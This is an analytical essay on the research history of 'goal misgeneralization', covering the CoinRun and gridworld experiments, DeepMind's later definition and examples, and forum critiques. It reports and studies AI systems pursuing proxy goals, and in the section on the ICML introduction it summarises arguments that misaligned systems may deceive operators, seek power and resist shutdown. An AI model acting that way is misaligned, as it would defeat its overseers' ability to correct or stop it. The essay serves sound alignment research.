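Definition 2.1 seems to admit some cases that Langosco and colleagues would not want to call goal misgeneralization. Their informal description requires the agent to appear to optimize a *different* reward. The formal definition omits this condition and requires only that the policy look goal-directed, whatever the goal.

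In one of the 2018 examples, a system in a gridworld took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon it could have reached in 36. It still counted as an agent, with a score of 72.04 against 83.53 for a device. If the episode had ended after 50 steps, the system would have earned nothing and so met both conditions of Definition 2.1, even though it was heading for the right balloon.

In CoinRun, an agent might cross most of a level, clearly pursuing the coin, and then run into an enemy just before reaching it. The agent gets zero reward, and its behavior might well be best described as pursuing a goal. In the CoinRun sweep, the team would count this as a capability failure because the agent died, but it could qualify as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1.

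The paper contains what is needed to fix this. Immediately after the definition, the authors point out that one can also infer which goal the agent is pursuing:

$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,p(R)$$

A third condition could require the most probable R to differ from the intended objective. This would work best on many trajectories together. If the cheese is in the upper right corner, a single path there fits both "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", but a dozen paths to the corner with the cheese in a different place each time fit only "go to the corner".

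### The critic and the wall

The other new tests concern the CoinRun network itself. They grew out of an analysis in the 2021 forum post that had not worked very well. For that analysis, the team had used a network and tools from a 2020 interpretability study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues. That study found that the network's critic appeared to attach positive value to the coin. It also identified features, or patterns of activity inside the network, one of which clearly responded to coins.

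When the team repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins, the coin generally no longer received positive value. The team also no longer found a distinct coin feature. Several features responded to scenes with coins, but often together with buzzsaws or colored ground. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

A forum reader gave several reasons for caution:

- Hilton's network had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so they were even less familiar to it than the team had realized.
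- The team had used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure their value. A coin feature might still have existed but been too weak for the method to select it.
- The example pictures for each feature show only the most extreme cases. A feature that gives coins a little weight can therefore appear to be mostly about coins.

The team had more success with the simpler approach of following the critic's estimate through a playthrough. The estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it saw the coin. But this was only one playthrough, and another reader asked whether they had tried more.

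For the conference paper, Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The rise towards the end is not surprising by itself, because in training an agent near the end of a level was about to get its reward. Comparing images with and without a coin is more informative. A critic that had learned to track the coin should give a lower estimate for the end of a level when no coin is there, and a higher one for the middle when a coin is there. Neither effect showed up clearly.

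The authors also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. In these maps, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. But the maps were hard to interpret, since even a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so the authors considered only the size of each effect, not its direction. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

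### Through the wall

This did not show whether the actor, which chooses the moves, was moving right or heading for the wall to which the critic assigned a high value. The two behaviors look the same on ordinary levels.

The team therefore made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or turn back if it overshoots, while one that just moves right should keep going. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3%.

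By contrast, the critic's estimate in a typical episode peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent then moved on to positions where the estimate was lower.

This is better evidence than the 2021 feature analysis because the team changed the one thing the two explanations disagreed about. It also means that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, although both use the same lower layers of the network to process the image. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases. A more ordinary reason may be that the two have different jobs. The actor chooses where to move next, and "right" is a useful answer to that. The critic estimates how soon the reward will arrive. Because the agent moves right for the whole level, the direction doesn't help with that estimate, but the wall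 does.

The paper concludes from this mismatch that even a critic that had learned the correct values might not have prevented the failure, since an actor can depart from what its critic rewards. Someone who inspected only this network's critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The test has a weakness. The agent had never been beyond a wall in training, because touching the coin ended the episode, so it might have learned to approach walls without learning what to do beyond them. But it would then be surprising for it to keep moving right every time after passing the wall, so "move right" remains the simpler explanation.

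### Would the CoinRun agent count as an agent?

The team computed the two mixtures only in the gridworld, so the paper never applies Definition 2.1 to the behavior it uses as its main example. The wall test makes it harder to guess what the result would be if it did.

"Move right" is almost a rule. Orseau and colleagues described a similar case, a system that walked straight ahead and turned whenever it met a wall. Their calculation strongly favored classifying it as a device, because "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained everything it did, though they wrote that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. If the observer's list of devices included "run right, and jump when something is in the way", the CoinRun agent might also be classified as a device. Under Definition 2.1, it would then not have misgeneralized a goal, since it had none.

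But the agent has to time its jumps and dodge moving enemies, and a short rule may not predict this behavior well. If the list contained only very simple devices, the agent would probably look goal-directed. Whether it counts as goal-directed depends on the observer's priors, and CoinRun does not determine which priors to use.

Other agents in the paper raise a similar difficulty. Orseau and colleagues studied a system that set off for one balloon and then switched to another. Without a prior that allows for changes of goal, it scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, where lower is better. With that prior, its score as an agent improved to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not use the switching prior. This was harmless in their gridworld, where nothing switches goals, but without the prior, an agent that collects keys and then opens chests might look like a device.

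Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a useful prior over goals and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. In the gridworld, the observer works out the best move from each of about 400 squares for each of about 400 goals, which a computer can do quickly. In CoinRun, each observation consists of 12,288 numbers, so a table with a row for every possible image would be too large to compute. The possible goals also include anything one could do in a level.

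A test requiring less computation would have been to train one network to get randomly placed coins and another to reach the end of the level, then check which better predicted the original agent's moves. This would have been feasible for a short list of candidate goals, but it would only have ranked the goals on that list, and the comparison with devices would still have needed a list of devices.

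The authors also mention that systems of several agents don't fit the framework naturally. Two players with opposite aims may each pursue a goal even though their combined behavior maximizes no sensible reward and follows no simple rule. An observer who treated the pair as one system might put it in the same category as the random walker. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) object that the definition applies only to reinforcement learning, and offer a more general one.

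### How much of the circularity remains

The 2022 definition makes progress in three ways on the problem the team found in 2021 with R_π, under which anything a policy does counts as a success. First, the calculation allows for mistakes, so a system can pursue a goal badly. Second, the definition compares the explanation that a system has a goal with the explanation that it follows a rule, and a description like R_π is of the second kind. Third, the list of goals for the gridworld does not include R_π.

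As a result, the definition can again classify some behavior as a capability failure. An agent that walks randomly no longer counts as succeeding at a goal of walking randomly. Two observers who agree on the priors will also reach the same verdict, which Dennett's informal test of usefulness could not guarantee.

But the third step is a decision by the team. Suppose the list of goals included an R_d for every device d, with the same weight that d has among the devices. Every device would then have a matching goal that explained the behavior equally well, and the comparison would no longer separate agents from devices. To prevent this, an observer has to exclude such goals or give them less weight than the devices they copy.

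Orseau and colleagues had run into this when they considered more general priors. One natural choice gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Under that prior, a device can contain a planner and a goal, and so imitate any agent with a fixed number of extra bits. The device description can therefore never score worse than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. If the prior also penalizes slow programs, the risk is the reverse, and "everything may look like an agent". They suggested doubling the length penalty on goals, which is sensible but does not follow from any observation.

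This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had argued no observer can avoid. The 2022 definition makes the assumption explicit in two priors, so others can argue about it. That is an improvement on 2021, when the same judgement was implicit in the word "useful".

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure with some of the same strengths and weaknesses. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, so this measure avoids the problem with the size of the coin's reward.

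This measure can score an agent separately for each goal, so one could compare how goal-directed the CoinRun agent is towards the coin and towards the end of the level. Definition 2.1 lacks this comparison. MacDermott and colleagues think their method may scale to neural networks, but they have demonstrated it only in small experiments.

The earlier ambiguity also arises here. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, unless the researcher adds a plus or minus sign to tell them apart. If the researcher doesn't know the goal and searches a class of reward functions that includes R_π, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score. So the researcher again has to decide which goals to consider. Langosco and colleagues could do this in the gridworld by listing the squares, but they had no such list for CoinRun.

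## How the paper's argument was recast for machine-learning reviewers

In 2021 and 2022 the team presented largely the same game experiments to three groups of readers. The forum post of June 2021 was for people who already worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. The preprint was for machine-learning researchers, though its argument still relied on ideas from the forum. The ICML paper had to persuade reviewers who might never have visited the forum. As you would expect, it added a formal definition, cited more mainstream research and used less forum vocabulary. But it was also more open about catastrophic risk than the preprint.

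### Three introductions to the same agents

The forum post begins with the alignment community's discussion of inner alignment and objective robustness since 2019. The team wrote that the problem might seem obvious to many of the post's readers, but hoped the examples would convince others, especially machine-learning researchers who study out-of-distribution robustness. It hoped they would do this much as the CoastRunners boat race had drawn attention to badly specified rewards. One commenter thought the CoastRunners clip had worked so well partly because it was funny and easy to share, and suggested making short clips of the CoinRun agent.

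In the preprint, Langosco and colleagues named the 2019 report on learned optimization, which introduced mesa-optimizers, as their main inspiration. They supposed that people who work with deep reinforcement learning generally knew such a failure was possible. But they thought nobody had said much about it as a separate kind, and they hoped to interest "a broader audience" in it.

The ICML paper starts from a problem its reviewers would already have recognized. Langosco and colleagues describe out-of-distribution robustness as fundamental because developers often can't collect training data that matches the conditions in which a model will be used. They then present goal misgeneralization as a particularly concerning case, an argument readers can follow without knowing what a mesa-optimizer is.

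The team also adjusted its claim of being first. In the forum post, the team wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an objective robustness failure empirically. The ICML paper repeats this claim under the new name and adds that the failure has "not been the focus of any previous academic work". The qualifier "academic" was needed because forum users had been discussing the failure for years.

The change of audience also softened the team's claim that a capable agent with the wrong goal is worse than an incapable one. The forum post calls highly competent but misaligned AIs "obviously riskier", while the ICML paper says only that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous". The paper's reason is that an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that has lost them can only cause accidents. It cites a theoretical paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's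 *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, for the first half of this argument. The second half is a little too dismissive, because accidents can be severe, as when an incompetent self-driving car fails to notice a pedestrian.

### The definition comes first

In the ICML paper, the authors list four main contributions:

- a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, with a test of it in a gridworld
- experiments in which agents trained on Procgen games show the failure
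- evidence that more varied training can reduce it
- an investigation of its causes, including the finding that the actor and the critic learn different proxies

The preprint's list did not include a formal definition. The project began with the idea of demonstrating the failure, but the demonstrations came second in the 2022 paper.

Putting the definition before the experiments makes sense for a conference paper. A reviewer who sees an agent run past a coin may object that this is an ordinary generalization failure with a dramatic name, and the definition gives the authors a reply. But this order fits the evidence less well, because the authors applied the definition only to gridworld paths they had generated to match each label, while nearly all the evidence that the failure happens comes from their trained game-playing networks.

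The authors also gave reviewers a reason to study the problem in reinforcement learning. They think it is hard to tell lost skills from wrong goals in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They point to the debate over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If a tiny change to a photograph makes a classifier mislabel the animal in it, the classifier may have malfunctioned, or it may have competently used a real pattern that people don't notice. They argue that the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, such as how far a jump will carry the agent, and goals roughly correspond to understanding the reward.

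This is a helpful way to introduce the distinction, but the paper's Definition 2.1 doesn't use it. The definition depends on whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains the agent's path, not on whether the agent understands jumps or rewards.

The ICML paper dropped a caveat from the preprint. In the preprint's limitations section, Langosco and colleagues wrote that their experiments showed that objective robustness failures exist but did not prove that such failures would occur in "problems of interest", though they thought there were good arguments that they would. The limitations discussed in the ICML paper concern the definition instead, such as how hard it is to compute. The earlier caveat was worth keeping, because altered video games are far removed from the AI systems people worry about, and the ICML paper's introduction goes much further than the preprint's in connecting the two.

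### A change of neighbors

The reference lists roughly show how the team repositioned the work. The 2021 figures below come from the longer of the two lists the team published that year.

| Kind of reference | 2021 preprint | ICML paper |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples and attacks | 10 | 3 |
| Power-seeking, shutdown and loss of control | 0 | 5 |
| Posts on the Alignment Forum and similar websites | 4 | 8 |
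| All references | 37 | 58 |

In 2021, adversarial examples were the main point of comparison. The preprint covers altered images and also adversarial policies, which attack an agent by acting in the same environment so that it sees something confusing. Adversarial research also supplied the preprint's account of out-of-distribution robustness, in which the designer cares about the worst result over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible test environments. In symbols, the designer wants the policy that achieves

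$$\max_\pi \min_{e \in \mathcal{F}} J_e(\pi)$$

where $J_e(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy π in environment e. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains two versions of CoinRun, one with the coin at the end and one with the coin in a random place. An agent that runs right does very well in the first version, but only its score in the second one counts.

The ICML paper replaces the worst-case requirement with a weaker one, good performance on data from a different distribution. This fits the experiments better, since the team tested each agent on one new kind of level, not on the worst of many. But the authors kept adversarial examples as a precedent. In both papers, they argue that the failure they describe deserves its own category because, like adversarial failures, it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems.

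In 2021, Langosco and colleagues already wrote that machine-learning models generally fail out-of-distribution because of spurious correlations, patterns that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. In 2022 they connected this explanation to two newer bodies of research. One is about shortcuts, the easy cues that networks often learn instead of what their designers intended. The other is about underspecification, where many patterns fit the training data equally well and the developer has to supply more information to choose between them. Their concession that the CoinRun failure is unavoidable if the network's inductive biases don't match the designer's intentions comes from the research on underspecification.

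They also added a paragraph on generalization in reinforcement learning, which they say has historically received little attention. They mention robots that train in simulation but must work in the real world, agents that learn from recorded data, and methods meant to make agents robust to changes in their environment. In the related-work section, they also explain why distribution shift is hard to avoid when an agent learns from its own experience. Each change to the policy changes the situations the agent gets into, and so the data it learns from. For example, a CoinRun agent that has just learned to survive the first enemy will start to see parts of the level it had never reached.

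The comparison with evolution also gained an academic source. The ICML paper credits Singh and colleagues (2010), who drew the same analogy while studying where an agent's rewards should come from. They also noted that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often do better *by the true reward* if it trains on a proxy. This complicates the usual moral of the analogy, because a taste for rich food may have helped people's ancestors have more descendants than a direct wish for descendants would have. A proxy can therefore be sensible to learn, and problems arise when conditions change.

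The 2021 preprint compared the failure to inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards can explain the same behavior, in its related-work section. The 2022 paper also made the comparison in the third paragraph of its introduction, stating that a "similar problem" can occur in ordinary reinforcement learning when several features of an environment predict the reward equally well during training. This was probably one of the more persuasive additions for reviewers, because it presents the CoinRun result as an extension of something well known rather than a curiosity from a video game.

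### Inner alignment in a footnote

The team had devoted a forum post to the meaning of "inner alignment", but the text of the ICML paper uses the term only once, in a footnote that also lists "subsystem reasoning", "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers" as older names from the same discussions. The term otherwise appears only in the reference list, in the titles of two of Hubinger's posts.

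In the footnote, which belongs to a paragraph on mesa-optimization, Langosco and colleagues write that "public non-academic discussions" of related concerns, and of the comparison with evolution, go back at least to 2016, and they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They are generous with credit, citing twice as many posts as in the longer 2021 list, though a forum reader might find "non-academic" a little cold. They were telling reviewers where the idea came from and why a search of the academic literature wouldn't have found it.

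The authors no longer present the 2019 report on mesa-optimizers as their main inspiration. They cite it for particular points, such as that it may be very hard to predict which objectives trained systems will have. They say that the report and the earlier discussions focused on goal misgeneralization *caused by* mesa-optimization, but that goal misgeneralization can also occur without it. They state that their own work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization.

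They give reasons for treating the two as separate problems:

- A mesa-optimizer might have the right objective and pursue it by unacceptable means. A system that makes predictions, for instance, could make them come true by influencing events.
- A mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power on the training distribution itself. Goal misgeneralization, as the authors define it, happens only out-of-distribution.

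The disclaimer was accurate and useful, because the team had worried in 2021 that readers would think the experiments demonstrated mesa-optimization. Reviewers were less likely than forum users to know the term, but those who did might have asked for evidence of a search process inside the network, and the team had none.

The authors defined their own contribution more narrowly, which also let them say more precisely what earlier work lacked. They write that the 2018 paper on the "reward-result gap" failed to note that some agents don't appear to be optimizing anything. Their own definition was meant to address this omission.

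### Catastrophe moves to the introduction

The paper mostly gained talk of catastrophe on its way from an AI safety forum through peer review at a mainstream conference, though it could easily have lost its most alarming passages.

In the preprint of 8 June 2021, the word "catastrophic" appears only in the Broader Impact statement, a short section after the limitations. Langosco and colleagues wrote that highly capable agents acting on misaligned objectives could be catastrophic in the real world, and that they wanted to make this risk "more tangible". They also considered how their research might do harm, since someone who understood these failures could deliberately change an agent's surroundings to make it pursue an unintended goal.

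The ICML paper has no Broader Impact statement, and the concern about deliberate misuse is gone. But its introduction has a paragraph on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors describe as keeping advanced AI systems safe although they are capable enough to escape human control. The argument has four steps:

1. Training a model on a reward R doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue R and not some proxy for it.
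2. A system that competently pursues a misaligned goal may seek power and deceive its operators, because doing so helps with many different goals.
3. If the system is highly advanced, this could lead to human disempowerment. It might, for example, prevent its operators from shutting it down.
4. If complex tasks are full of proxies, it may be very hard to predict which goals a trained system will have.

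The experiments support the first step, for small networks in simple games, and give a few examples of the proxies in the fourth step. For power-seeking, deception and shutdown, the paper relies on other people's arguments, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper by Turner and colleagues on why optimal policies tend to seek power. The CoinRun agent didn't deceive or resist anyone. The missing caveat about "problems of interest" would have been most useful here.

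The team knew about the idea of power-seeking before 2022, since the shorter of the two 2021 reference lists includes the paper by Turner and colleagues. The later paper connects that idea to the failure more directly and earlier in the text.

The ICML paper also raises the subject outside its introduction. In the section that defines goal misgeneralization, the authors write that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly and catastrophically as their capabilities increase. They relate this to "machine learning safety", citing a 2021 survey of open problems by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. According to ICML's programme, Hendrycks had also helped organize the 2021 workshop where the team showed its poster, so at least one person on the mainstream side of this audience was already interested in safety. In the related-work section, the authors say they chose to study the failure because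 Hubinger and colleagues, and also Mikulik, had argued that it could be catastrophic.

For the July 2021 poster, Langosco and Sharkey wrote that objective robustness failures present "different risks" from the usual robustness problems, because the agents use their capabilities to pursue the wrong objective. The ICML abstract doesn't mention risk and instead gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong location. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues describe their "threat model", a term from computer security, as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal". The slides don't mention AGI or human disempowerment.

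People who read only the abstract or watched the talk would therefore have learned less about danger than readers of the 2021 abstract, while those who read the introduction would have learned much more. Safety also gets little emphasis in the keywords on the conference's page for the paper, where it appears only in a shared category, "Fairness, Equity, Justice and Safety".

The paper that ICML published still discussed AGI in its introduction, but none of this proves that reviewers welcomed that paragraph. They may have disliked it, or the authors may have submitted a longer one and shortened it.

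### Who did what

The preprint lists Jack Koch first and gives no affiliations. The ICML paper lists Lauro Langosco first and Koch second, and moves Lee Sharkey from last place to third. An asterisk marks these three as equal contributors, so their order is little indication of how much each did.

James Le, an author of the preprint, is not on the author list of the 2022 ICML paper. The paper doesn't mention Le in its statement of contributions or its acknowledgements, and it doesn't explain the change.

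The statement of contributions makes it possible to match most of the paper to particular people:

| Person | Affiliation | Credited work |
|---|---|---|
| Lauro Langosco | University of Cambridge | Had the idea of demonstrating the failure; helped train the CoinRun agent and alter the games; ran the CoinRun and maze sweeps; helped design the gridworld test; helped write the paper |
| Jack Koch | None given | Had the same idea independently; helped train the CoinRun agent; helped write the paper |
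| Lee Sharkey | University of Tübingen | Suggested Procgen and devised the CoinRun demonstration; helped train the agent; devised and ran the actor and critic tests with Langosco's help; made the attribution maps; helped write the paper |
| Jacob Pfau | University of Edinburgh | Helped train the CoinRun agent and alter the games |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Proposed the agents-and-devices definition and the cheese-region sweep; helped design the gridworld test; did much of the writing and presentation |
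| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind, London | Ran the gridworld test |

Orseau's affiliation comes from the later preprints, because Orseau joined too late to be an official author of the ICML paper. In that paper, the other authors thank Orseau and write that the contributions were "worthy of authorship". Their slides for the talk listed six authors, including Orseau, while the official programme listed five.

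Krueger joined after the first preprint, and the statement credits Krueger with "major contributions to the writing and presentation", which account for much of what changed between the two papers. Krueger also proposed the approach behind the definition that the new paper listed as its first contribution, and had a background in the research area the paper was now aimed at. The new paper cites a 2021 paper on out-of-distribution generalization with Krueger as first author, but the camp team had already cited it in the preprint, before Krueger was involved.

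The statement isn't enough to credit Krueger with the whole recasting. It lists Krueger, Koch, Langosco and Sharkey as the writers without dividing the text between them, so it doesn't show who wrote the paragraph on AGI or who moved inner alignment into a footnote.

### What is known about the reviews

The work went through review at least twice, first for the 2021 workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*. The workshop's *Author Instructions* (2021) required authors to address relevant reviewer feedback, keep the main text to four pages and submit a final version by 12 July. The team may therefore have had comments from machine-learning reviewers almost a year before the conference paper came out.

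No reviews of the poster or the conference paper appear to be public. The conference's page for the paper and the official proceedings record include the abstract and author list but no reviews. The programme lists the paper for both a spotlight talk and a poster, but doesn't show which parts the reviewers liked or wanted changed.

The team posted no new version between June 2021 and June 2022, when it presumably submitted the paper, received reviews and revised it. The differences between the public versions therefore reflect a whole year's work, and reviewers were only one influence on it.

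Some of the other influences are easy to identify. Besides Krueger, the authors thank Adam Gleave, Robert Kirk and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov for comments on drafts. The preprint's acknowledgments list only Gleave among these commenters. Kirk was the first author of a survey of generalization in deep reinforcement learning, which the ICML paper recommends as an overview. His comments could explain the new paragraph on that subject as well as a reviewer's could. The survey came out in November 2021, so the team couldn't have cited it in the preprint. Nor could they have cited a 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, which the ICML paper cites for the claim that agents with imperfect proxies can fail suddenly.

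The authors also had this audience in mind from the start. Their forum post was indirectly addressed to researchers who study out-of-distribution robustness, and a month later they took the work to a workshop full of them. They knew without a reviewer telling them that such readers would want familiar references and a definition.

Of the changes to the paper, the gridworld test looks most like a response to a reviewer, though it may not have been one. Orseau ran it after the deadline for adding authors, so at least part of the paper's first-listed contribution came late, and reviewers often ask for tests of a new definition. But Langosco and Krueger had written the specification for the test, and they could have planned it before anyone reviewed the paper.

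## How later researchers defined and used the new term

In October 2022, three months after the ICML conference, Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and their colleagues at DeepMind published their own paper on the failure, *Goal Misgeneralization*. Under their definition, which isn't limited to reinforcement learning, the system must also have been able to do what its designers wanted. The ICML paper's Definition 2.1 doesn't include that condition. Later researchers often cite the two papers together, although many define the term more loosely than either paper does.

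### The DeepMind definition

Shah and colleagues first consider any learning system that selects a function by its score on training data. Two functions can both score well in training and still behave differently on new inputs. Which one the system learns depends on its inductive biases and on chance, such as a network's random initial weights. This description covers every kind of misgeneralization, so they add two terms to identify the kind that involves a goal.

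A model is *capable* of a task if people can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or training the model on a little extra data. The model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. A model misgeneralizes a goal if, in the test setting, it has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

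A researcher could apply Shah and colleagues' definition of capability to CoinRun by briefly retraining the agent on levels with moved coins. If it learned to fetch them much faster than an untrained agent, it already had the capability before the retraining. A forum reader suggested something similar in 2019 to tell incompetence from a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional, and they don't specify how fast counts as "quickly".

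### Following the wrong guide

In the paper's main example, an agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, the world often contains a bot that visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

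The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and received repeated penalties, although its observations include its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the penalties. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They class this as a capability failure.

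An agent that stands still or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the anti-expert scores far below zero. This is direct evidence that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one, a claim the ICML paper supported mainly by argument. The result depends on the penalties, though, since in CoinRun an agent that runs past the coin and one that hits an enemy both earn nothing.

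The example also weakens the complaint that such failures are contrived, because the DeepMind team found the failure in an agent that other researchers had built to study how agents learn from one another.

Another objection to the CoinRun result is that training didn't show the agent which goal its designers meant. A smaller experiment addresses this. In a gridworld, an agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroy monsters. The team trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had never earned reward for a shield, so its training did contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The failure was only partial, and agents trained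 on 100-step episodes didn't show it.

### "What's 6?"

The language-model example uses Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The team gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues, which served as training data. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for both values before answering.

Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 after the user replied that it was 6. The prompt had included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

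The two definitions treat this case differently:

| Requirement | ICML paper, Definition 2.1 | DeepMind paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Goal-directed behavior | A goal must explain the behavior better than a fixed rule does | The behavior must fit some goal other than the intended one |
| Poor result in the new setting | Low reward | The behavior doesn't fit the intended goal |
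| Ability to do the intended task | Not required | Required |

Definition 2.1 doesn't cover Gopher, because nobody had trained it on a reward for this task. Even a version of the definition adapted to language models might exclude it, since the short rule "ask a question first" could explain the behavior better than a goal does. A grader who checked only final answers would see no failure, because Gopher eventually got the right answer. Its behavior counts as a failure because the intended goal included not bothering the user unnecessarily.

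The last row matters more in games. Suppose the coin is on a ledge that the agent has never learned to reach, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Under Definition 2.1, this could count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, which is more sensible, since an agent whose goal was the coin would also have failed to get it.

Under their definition, any behavior fits the "goal" of behaving in exactly that way, a problem the camp team had run into in 2021. To exclude such empty goals, Shah and colleagues required the model in each of their examples to score nearly as well as possible on some "non-trivial task". Readers must still judge which tasks are trivial, a judgment that the ICML paper's definition builds into its priors.

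### Wrong feedback and incomplete feedback

Shah and colleagues use three objectives to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to train the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives are the same because the designers want the agent to get the coin and reward it for doing so, but the revealed objective is to reach the end of the level.

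A gap between the ideal objective and the design objective leads to specification gaming, because the feedback is wrong. A gap between the design objective and the revealed objective is goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but incomplete because several goals fit it.

In a real product, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that human raters helped train to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then answered harmful ones the same way, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent.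 The DeepMind team listed the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

They also equated the second gap with inner misalignment and described mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization. The camp team had been more cautious about both terms.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

In 2023 a critic on the Alignment Forum argued that the name conflates two problems and describes neither well. Both involve an AI that makes people happy throughout its training. In the first, the AI does pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from its designers' in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough to bring such cases about, it might keep everyone permanently drugged. In the second, the AI never pursued happiness. It had several drives whose combined effect happened to be making people happy, and new abilities or surroundings changed that effect.

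The critic thought the name fit the second problem especially badly. Evolution never gave people the concept of genetic fitness as a goal, so those who use contraception aren't extending that concept incorrectly. The two problems also need different remedies. For the first, designers have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, and for the second they have to get the AI to care about one thing instead of a jumble. The critic worried that people who merge the two will dismiss both because they expect a smarter AI to understand what "happy" means. A smarter AI probably will understand the word, but it may still pursue something else.

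One of the ICML paper's authors replied that the first problem isn't goal misgeneralization, because the term only covers systems that do badly on their training objective. An AI that is rewarded for making people happy, and does so by drugging them, is doing well on that objective, so its designers specified the objective badly. The second problem does count as goal misgeneralization, and the author agreed that the two need different solutions.

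This reply works if the training objective gives a definite score to situations outside training. CoinRun's objective does, because the program checks whether the agent has touched the coin. An objective based on human ratings may not give one, because nobody has rated a world of drugged people. The author seemed aware of this problem, calling it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond training. The author also admitted that the definition had many flaws, but knew of no alternative with much smaller ones.

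Another commenter objected that the prefix in "misgeneralization" suggests there is a naturally correct way to generalize, when often the programmer just didn't like the result. The commenter suggested "malgeneralization" but worried that people would take it as short for "malicious generalization". A defender of the term pointed out that programmers already say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they had planned.

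"Malgeneralization" doesn't seem to have caught on, though it resembles an older usage. In 2018, Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" generalization failures, in which an agent stops being capable, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective.

### Rare counterexamples and minimax regret

The 2021 experiments left open how often an agent keeps a proxy goal when some of its training contradicts that goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this question more directly. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and five colleagues, including David Krueger from the ICML paper, divided game levels into two kinds. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. On a distinguishing level, some policy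 that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than an amount C.

Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The researchers don't have to decide whether the agent is goal-directed, because the formalization compares only the rewards policies receive under two reward functions.

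Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training can produce any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this one. But if 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy can lose more than 0.45 on average after deployment. In general, whenever α is no larger than the tolerance ε, training can produce a policy that misgeneralizes. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

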